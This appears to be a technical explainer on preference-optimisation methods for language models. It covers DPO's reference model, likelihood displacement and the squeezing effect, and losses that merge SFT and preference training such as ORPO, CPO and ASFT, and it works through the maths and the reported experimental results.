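Using Llama 3, the stronger reference model, didn't help Mistral 7B, and using Mistral Instruct, the weaker one, prevented Tulu from improving at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model must resemble the model being trained. Mistral 7B and Mistral Instruct share a base model, while Tulu and Llama 3 have similar architectures and probably similar pretraining data.

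This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four combinations of models, and there was no way to measure the resemblance. Tulu gains only 0.7 points, about the size of the standard error that other researchers report for this benchmark. The result for Mistral is much clearer. Its score comes close to the reference model's without passing it, and the best beta was 1, a hundred times higher than with the SFT model as reference. Both facts suggest that training partly copied the stronger model's preferences between answers.

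### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

A better reference model still ranks many pairs wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) tested three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback: the base model, an SFT model, and an SFT model further trained with SimPO. Even the SimPO model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs.

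On these pairs, what DPO trains differs from what the model does when someone uses it. The loss rewards improvement over the reference, but the model writes answers according to its own probabilities, with no reference involved. Let $m_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ the same margin under the reference model. The strength of DPO's push on a pair is proportional to

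$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues illustrate what they call premature satisfaction with an example in which beta is 1. The reference model's margin on a pair is −3, and the trained model's margin has risen to −1. The trained model still ranks the pair wrongly, but because its margin has improved by 2, the weight on the pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

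To fix this, they replace $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$. The loss then treats the reference as neutral on pairs it ranks wrongly and is unchanged on the rest. In the example, the push becomes 0.73. They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO for short, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO and needs no new samples.

The effect is smaller at typical settings than in their example. With beta at 0.01, the push on the same pair would be 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under Hybrid-DPO. The change matters only when margins are much larger, as they can be for long answers, because log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

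The benefit was moderate in a comparison at that beta, where both methods started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B and used identical data and settings. Hybrid-DPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons between the two models' answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers to DPO, with a weight of 0.03, raised DPO's win rate to 26.1% but hardly changed its ranking accuracy (56.3%).

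The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and requires a larger margin between chosen and rejected answers. Across the Llama 3 models, this version scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on average. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the new treatment of wrongly ranked pairs accounts for only about half of the gain.

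Hybrid-DPO also relies on accurate labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the label is sometimes wrong when the reference model is right. In those cases, DPO's weaker push limits the harm, while Hybrid-DPO keeps pushing the model towards the worse answer.

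## Why can training go wrong from a weak start?

Lowering the probability of a rejected answer changes the probability of every other answer. If the starting model already gives the rejected answer a low probability and another answer a much higher one, training can make that other answer more likely while the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely. This explains DPO's failures better than an older argument about bad starting points, which doesn't hold when the reference model is a copy of the starting model. But more SFT isn't a simple fix, because longer SFT can speed up these drops in probability, which also occur in well-trained models.

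### The argument about bad starting points

The usual theoretical explanation of DPO's sensitivity to SFT comes from Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They describe each preference pair by two ratios:

$$x_1 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

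This is the usual DPO loss in different symbols, since $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the logarithms of $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $s = 1/\big(1 + (x_1/x_2)^\beta\big)$, the derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta s}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta s}{x_2}$$

The derivative for the chosen answer is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of the derivative for the rejected answer. Feng and colleagues expect $x_1$ to rise above 1 during training and $x_2$ to fall below it, which makes this ratio less than 1. If $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 0.5, for example, the derivative for the rejected answer is four times as large. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

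To see how SFT affects training, they plot the gradient for every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and consider where a model would start. A poor SFT model might start in the lower-left corner, where both answers are unlikely and the gradient does little to favour the chosen one, or in the upper-right corner, where both are likely and small gradients slow training.

In standard DPO, however, every model starts at the same point, because the reference model is a copy of the starting model. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exactly 1, whether SFT went well or badly, and the derivatives there are $-\beta/2$ and $\beta/2$, equal in size. The figure shows different starting regions only because Feng and colleagues set both reference probabilities to 1 when they drew it. They say that leaving out these constants only stretches or compresses the picture. But the right amount of stretching differs for each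 model and pair, and applying it moves all the starting points to the same place, so the figure at best describes a loss without a reference model.

The claim that DPO pushes harder on rejected answers also depends on the scale. Training changes a model's weights, and the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta c\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big), \qquad c = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_l - \Delta_w)\big)$$

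as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) write it in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The two log-probabilities have the same coefficient with opposite signs. The factor $x_2/x_1$ disappears because the derivative with respect to $\log x_1$ is $x_1$ times the derivative with respect to $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$. In the example, the derivative for the rejected answer is four times as large, but a 1% change in $x_2$ is only a quarter the size of a 1% change in $x_1$. The loss responds equally to both.

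Feng and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Their argument also predicts that chosen answers gain probability slowly, but in practice they often lose it. They remark informally that the two gradients partly counteract each other when the chosen and rejected answers are similar, which is closer to the later explanations.

### How a chosen answer loses probability

DPO pushes the chosen answer up, but the push against the rejected answer acts on the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show that one small training step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

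$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ measures how much a change to the weights that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. The chosen answer loses probability when this inner product is larger than the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient.

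Suppose the gradients of the two log-probabilities have squared lengths of 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to −1 and the rejected answer's in proportion to −4. The gap between them grows in proportion to 3, so the loss falls even though both answers become less likely. If the squared lengths were swapped, both answers would become more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found the larger gradient on the rejected answer, the case in which both answers can become less likely.

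The starting model matters here in a way it doesn't in Feng and colleagues' argument. Every pair starts with the same coefficient, $\beta/2$, but the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ depend on the model, so training on the same pair can raise the probability of the chosen answer in one model and lower it in another.

### The squeezing effect

If both answers lose probability, others must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace where it goes. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. One unit gradient step that only lowers the log-probability of a rejected token changes the scores as follows:

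$$z_l \to z_l - (1 - p_l), \qquad z_i \to z_i + p_i \;\text{ for every other token}$$

The most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost.

In an example with three possible one-token answers, the starting model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.06, the rejected answer 0.04 and the third answer 0.90. The step raises the chosen answer's score by 0.06, lowers the rejected answer's by 0.96 and raises the third answer's by 0.90. Before rescaling, this multiplies their probabilities by 1.06, 0.38 and 2.46 respectively. The results add up to 2.29, and dividing by that total leaves the chosen answer with a probability of 0.028, less than half of what it had. The table shows the same step from three starting points.

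| Starting probabilities (third answer, chosen, rejected) | After the step |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.966, 0.028, 0.007 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| 0.04, 0.06, 0.90 | 0.045, 0.069, 0.885 |

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a simple classifier, such a step always lowers the probability of the rejected option and always raises that of the most likely remaining option. The effect on the other options depends on the starting probabilities. Those options tend to lose more probability when one option dominates and when the rejected option was unlikely to begin with, as in the top row.

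In the bottom row, the rejected answer is the model's usual answer, and lowering its probability raises the probability of both others. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO often works better on pairs of answers generated by the model itself. The model is more likely to assign low probability to answers from other models or from people.

The example so far omits DPO's push on the chosen answer. Adding that push at equal strength cancels the side effects exactly. The chosen answer's score rises by 1, the rejected answer's falls by 1, and the third answer's doesn't change. Starting from the top row, the probabilities become 0.835, 0.151 and 0.014, so the chosen answer's probability more than doubles. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation in an appendix. They maintain that squeezing still dominates when the chosen and rejected tokens follow different text, but leave the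 interaction between the two pushes to future work.

### Why it returns in real models

Real answers are longer than one token. In the earlier example about autumn leaves, the chosen answer began "The green pigment" and the rejected one "Leaves turn yellow". At the first word, both pushes act on the same set of probabilities, so their side effects can cancel. From the second word on, the preceding text differs between the two answers, so the pushes act on different sets of probabilities and their side effects no longer cancel in this way. Because all these predictions use the same weights, the side effects can spread to other answers, including the chosen one.

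A single token can lose probability too, because a language model can't adjust each token's score independently. Each score is the inner product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and the token's own vector. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

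Imagine token vectors with only one coordinate: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is −1 − (−2) = +1, so the hidden value rises. If it rises by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but lost to its opposite. (Training also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.)

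Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
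|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. It is harmless when the probability goes to an equally good answer, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", but is called catastrophic when it goes to an answer with the opposite meaning. Base models that had skipped SFT behaved similarly, so the problem can occur without a bad SFT stage.

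### What happens to full answers

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset or UltraFeedback. During DPO, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random words. All of these log-probabilities fell, after at most a brief rise.

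The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at every position in the chosen answer, and the sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves only from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and a model that gives them more and more probability may start repeating phrases. The endless turn markers from the Mistral model trained with DPO alone would fit this pattern, though a missing stop signal also explains them.

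However, squeezing does not explain why starting from a base model gives worse results. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, with the same learning rate in both stages. The tracked answers lost probability faster after longer SFT. They attribute this to SFT on chosen answers, which makes the model's predictions more concentrated and eventually lowers the probability of rejected answers, bringing the model closer to the case in the top row of the squeezing table. This may partly explain why longer DPO training hurt Zephyr when SFT had lasted more than one epoch.

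A faster fall in probability doesn't always mean worse answers, because SFT also changes which continuations are most probable. A base model's most probable continuation of a question may be another question. After SFT, it is more likely to be a reasonable answer, so concentrating probability on it does less harm. This would reconcile Ren and Sutherland's result with the evidence that some SFT helps, but they didn't test it. Their comparisons of answer quality all start from models with two epochs of SFT.

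### Which pairs cause the fall

Razin and colleagues also derived a score that predicts which pairs will lower the chosen answer's probability. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the model's hidden vectors just before the $k$-th token of the chosen and rejected answers. Like Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' condition, the score compares the overlap between the two answers with the strength of the chosen answer. The score depends on the starting model, and a developer can compute it for a whole dataset before training.

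When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs. Similarity in wording, which earlier researchers had blamed for the loss, did not predict it. Length played a part, since high-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one.

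The most worrying result concerns safety. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above answers that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates also fell on held-out test prompts. For more than 70% of the training prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one, much like "Never" and "No". The lost probability went to answers that complied.

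Neither model was a weak starting point in the usual sense, and both trained on their own answers, which should have limited the squeezing effect. So starting with a competent model and training it on pairs of its own answers doesn't guarantee that DPO is safe.

Filtering the preference pairs solved the problem in these experiments. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate dropped again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a loss with such a term largely avoided the fall in the probability of chosen responses, though the paper had no run without the term for comparison.

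### When the fall does no harm

Developers need not always stop the chosen answers from losing probability. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the average log-probability of the chosen answers with the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. As the log-probability fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. A variant of DPO with a penalty strong enough to prevent any fall did worse than plain DPO. The researchers recommend penalising the fall only when it exceeds a set amount.

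A small fall in a chosen answer's probability is easier to tolerate in open-ended chat, where many equally good paraphrases can gain the probability it loses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on maths and reasoning, and suggests that this displacement can be harmful there because few answers are correct.

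The first epoch of DPO can show which chosen answers will keep losing probability. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% with the paper's own loss, SquaredPO, which pulls an answer back towards the reference model more strongly as its probability falls.

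### Changing the starting model

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. This makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins, so lowering their probability should do less damage to the probabilities of other answers. DPO can still separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones afterwards.

They tried this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset, using two epochs of SFT. The table shows how often judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained with standard SFT and the same amount of DPO.

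| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, training on worse answers made the model slightly worse. After DPO it was ahead, but the judges disagreed about by how much. Each figure comes from just under 1,000 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so Claude's 51.5% could be due to chance. The extended SFT stage also had twice as many examples, which could have contributed to the later gain.

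In a more recent test, the remedy did not protect the chosen answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compared the remedy with several alternative losses on Pythia-410M, again using 5,000 of Anthropic's pairs. The numbers are changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model, and the margin is the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
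|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The extra SFT reduced the damage to unrelated answers, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland's account, but the log-probability of the chosen answers fell as far as before. A fall of 12 makes a whole answer over 100,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it lowers the probability of each by about 11%.

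Mouiche and Bahi propose Gate-DPO, which multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks as that answer becomes unlikely. In the version shown here, the factor is close to 1 when the rejected answer's tokens have a typical probability of 0.2, one half at 0.1, and less than 0.01 near zero. DPO therefore almost stops lowering the rejected answer's probability once it is already very low.

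Comparing methods that widen the margin by similar amounts is fairer than comparing each with plain DPO, because a larger margin usually means a larger change to the model. SFT on both answers, IPO and Gate-DPO all widened the margin by between 8 and 9. Of these, IPO and Gate-DPO, which change the loss, limited the fall in the chosen answers' probability far better than SFT on both answers, which changes the starting model. These figures come from one very small model after five or six epochs of preference training. A single epoch is common for larger models, so the falls in an ordinary DPO run may be smaller.

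## How can one loss on preference pairs replace both stages?

A single loss can replace both stages if one term raises the probability of the chosen answer, as SFT does, and another favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. ORPO, CPO and ASFT all combine these terms without a reference model. ORPO, the best known, produced good chat models directly from base models, but the two-stage models its developers trained for comparison were suspiciously weak. DPO with an added NLL term also combines the two, but the NLL term usually has so little weight that the model still needs a separate SFT stage first.

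### SFT makes rejected answers more likely too

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from a side effect of SFT. Training OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's preference dataset made the rejected answers more likely too, and sometimes they had a higher log-probability than the chosen ones.

Much of what SFT teaches about a chosen answer also applies to the rejected one, and the SFT loss has no term to counter this. Earlier researchers had reduced repetition by penalising a model for giving high probability to tokens it had just used. Hong and colleagues wanted a similar penalty that would work during SFT on any rejected answer, without a hand-made list of unwanted tokens.

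### The ORPO loss

ORPO first turns an answer's log-probability into an average per token:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, and $P_\theta$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer. A long answer therefore doesn't score lower just for being long. A value of 0.75 gives odds of 3. With $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the chosen and rejected answers, the full loss is

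$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_w \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_w}{\text{odds}_l}\right)$$

The SFT part has full weight, and lambda multiplies only the preference part.

Suppose $P_w$ is 0.4, $P_l$ is 0.3 and lambda is 0.1. The odds are 0.667 and 0.429, and their ratio is 1.556. The NLL is 0.916 and the odds-ratio loss is 0.496. The total loss is therefore 0.916 + 0.1 × 0.496, or 0.966, and the weighted odds-ratio term makes up about 5% of it.

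That share is not a measure of influence, because training follows the slope of the loss and not its height. Adding a constant to either part would change the share without changing the training at all. The slope of the odds-ratio loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\,\delta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right), \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}_w/\text{odds}_l}$$

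The factor $\delta$ is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected answer and close to 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. The factor in brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Hong and colleagues print this gradient without the minus sign. Dividing by $1-P$ strengthens the push more when an answer is likely, although they write the opposite. The multiplier is 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1 and 10 when $P$ is 0.9.

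In the example, $\delta$ is 0.39. The SFT part pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of 1. The preference part is small by this measure too. It adds 0.065 to the upward push and pushes the rejected answer's log-probability down with a strength of 0.056.

What this does to the two answers depends on how their gradients interact. The last section used an example in which the gradients had squared lengths of 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and an inner product of 5. With those values, one small training step changes the two log-probabilities in these proportions:

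| Lambda | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT alone) | +4.00 | +5.00 |
| 0.1 | +3.98 | +4.82 |
| 1 | +3.81 | +3.23 |

SFT alone raises the probability of the rejected answer more than that of the chosen one. In a single step, adding the preference term with a weight (lambda) of 0.1 hardly changes this, while a weight of 1 reverses it. But the small effect at 0.1 adds up over many steps. It also matters more late in training, because once the model fits the chosen answers about as well as it can, the SFT gradients from different examples largely cancel out.

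Hong and colleagues varied lambda when training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. At 0.1, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers stayed close together, and the rejected answers did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely and the gap between them was wider, so even an SFT term at full weight doesn't guarantee that chosen answers gain probability.

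Raising the weight lambda from 0.1 to 1.0 worsened MT-Bench results on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where questions tend to have one right answer, but improved them on role-play, the humanities and science. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for their main Mistral models, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters.

### Why odds and not probabilities?

A simpler loss would compare $P_w$ with $P_l$ directly. Hong and colleagues argue that this would lower the probability of rejected answers too much while the model is still learning to answer. Log-odds cover a wider range than log-probabilities, so a smaller change in probability produces the same margin.

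The odds-ratio loss falls to 0.127, for example, when the log of the ratio reaches 2. If the chosen answer's probability stays at 0.4, the rejected answer's probability has to fall to 0.083. If the loss used a ratio of probabilities instead of odds, it would have to fall to 0.054. If that loss also multiplied the log-ratio by a beta of 0.2, one of the two values Hong and colleagues considered, the rejected answer's probability would have to fall to about 0.00002.

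In a comparison on UltraFeedback, training with the probability ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of rejected answers below −4, which corresponds to a typical token probability of under 2%. With the odds ratio, this happened only once the model had begun to overfit. Both runs used the same settings, which may not have suited the probability ratio.

The argument depends on averaging over tokens, because a whole answer with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, and odds and probability are practically identical at that size. Even with averages, the odds ratio is close to the probability ratio for unlikely answers. For example, averages of 0.10 and 0.05 give a probability ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.11.

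Comparing ORPO with other variants of DPO in *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show that the preference part of ORPO's loss is close to a length-normalised DPO loss without a reference model, in which beta is $1/(1-P_l)$ and so differs from pair to pair. In the worked example, beta is 1.43, and the approximate loss is 0.509 compared with an exact value of 0.496. SimPO, another loss of this kind, usually runs with a much larger beta. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, tried 2 and 10. ORPO's mildness may therefore come as much from its small beta and small lambda as from its use of odds.

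### ORPO's results

The main experiments trained base models on UltraFeedback alone. The table shows win rates without length correction, because the experiments predate the length-controlled score or did not use it. The Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr figures come from the official leaderboard.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
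| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.41% | 12.20% |

The last row is the paper's headline result, but that model trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, so the 11.33% from the original dataset is a fairer comparison with Zephyr's 10.99%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly one point, so neither ORPO model is clearly ahead, and on AlpacaEval 1 the model trained on the original data is behind. On MT-Bench, the ORPO models scored 7.23 and 7.32, compared with 7.34 for the best Zephyr model. Matching Zephyr is still impressive, because ORPO did it in one pass through UltraFeedback, without the 200,000 UltraChat dialogues that Zephyr used for SFT.

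ORPO's advantage is much larger in the Phi-2 comparison, but the baselines are too weak to make it a convincing test. SFT alone scored 0.11% on AlpacaEval 2, or about one win in 805 comparisons, and adding DPO raised that only to 0.78%. With Llama 2, both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO produced output that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. They take this as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. A fault in the setup seems at least as likely, since most of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the same chosen answers.

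The training settings also differed. Hong and colleagues trained SFT for one epoch. They ran ORPO on Phi-2 and Llama 2 for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They trained DPO at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times Zephyr's, and its validation loss usually began to rise by the third epoch.

They also compared methods on the small OPT models, with a reward model choosing the better answer. ORPO beat SFT at every size. Its win rates against DPO were:

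| Model | Anthropic's data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO's advantage grows with model size. Their figures rise with size but cover only three small models, and the same DPO settings may have suited some sizes better than others.

The Mistral models remained weak at coding and mathematics, which Hong and colleagues suspect is due to a lack of training data. This is a drawback of using one dataset for everything. In a two-stage pipeline, the SFT data can include thousands of worked maths solutions that have no rejected counterpart. ORPO can't use such solutions, although other merged methods accept a separate set of example answers.

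ORPO also made Phi-2's answers less varied. When the model answered the same prompt five times, the answers had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 after SFT and DPO. That could matter to a developer who plans to run GRPO next.

### Memory and computation

DPO keeps two models in memory, the one being trained and a frozen reference. ORPO needs only the model being trained, which saves about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

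For each preference pair, DPO runs both answers through both models, which takes four forward passes, while ORPO needs two. ORPO saves about a quarter of the computation per pair rather than half, because both methods must also compute gradients for the model in training, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass.

DPO can match much of the saving ORPO gets from having no reference model. DPO's reference model never changes and its training answers are fixed, so a developer can calculate the reference probabilities once, store them and remove the reference model before training begins. ORPO also removes the need for a separate SFT run, but how much training this saves depends on how many epochs ORPO itself needs.

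### CPO and ASFT

CPO also adds the SFT loss to a comparison without a reference model, but it compares the probabilities of whole answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\ell_w \;-\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the total log-probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers. CPO's developers designed it for machine translation, where the two answers are usually of similar length, but in chat the lengths may differ. Suppose, as before, that the probability per token is 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.3 for the rejected one, with beta at 0.1. If both answers have 100 tokens, CPO's preference loss is 0.05 and the pair needs little further training. If the rejected answer has only 50 tokens, its total probability is much higher than the chosen answer's, and the loss is 3.19. ORPO's preference loss is 0.496 in both cases.

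CPO therefore strongly raises the probability of a longer chosen answer simply because it is longer. DPO partly avoids this by comparing each answer's probability with the one the reference model gives it, which is also low for long answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seven methods for one epoch, the CPO model wrote the longest answers, about 13% longer than the ORPO model's.

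ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO but scores each answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log P_w - \lambda\big[\log \sigma(\log \text{odds}_w) + \log \sigma(-\log \text{odds}_l)\big]$$

The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability, so $\sigma(\log \text{odds}_w)$ is just $P_w$ and $\sigma(-\log \text{odds}_l)$ is $1 - P_l$. Gorbatovski and colleagues use this to simplify the loss:

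$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda \log(1 - P_l)$$

ASFT is thus SFT with a little extra weight on the chosen answer, plus a penalty on the rejected answer that fades as that answer becomes unlikely.

The same substitution shows how ASFT relates to ORPO. The ratio inside ORPO's preference part becomes

$$\sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_w}{\text{odds}_l}\right) = \frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)}$$

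Taking logarithms of the numerator and denominator separately gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} + \lambda \log\big[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The sum in square brackets is the chance that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities $P_w$ and $P_l$ happens. It can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and ORPO's loss is never higher than ASFT's. If $P_w = 0.4$ and $P_l = 0.3$, the sum is 0.46. ASFT's preference part is then 1.273, and adding $\log 0.46 = -0.777$ gives ORPO's 0.496.

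Lowering an upper bound on a loss doesn't always lower the loss itself, so Gorbatovski and colleagues claim too much when they write that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's. For example, if the probability of the chosen answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and that of the rejected answer from 0.3 to 0.5, the preference part of ASFT's loss falls from 1.273 to 1.204, while ORPO's rises from 0.496 to 0.511. Both parts still reach their minimum at the same point, where the chosen answer has a probability of 1 and the rejected answer 0.

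ORPO and ASFT differ more importantly when both answers become less likely. Suppose $P_w$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and $P_l$ from 0.3 to 0.067. The odds ratio is still 1.556, so ORPO's preference part stays at 0.496, much as DPO's loss can stay the same when both probabilities fall. ASFT's preference part rises from 1.273 to 2.372. In ORPO, only the separate SFT term penalises the fall.

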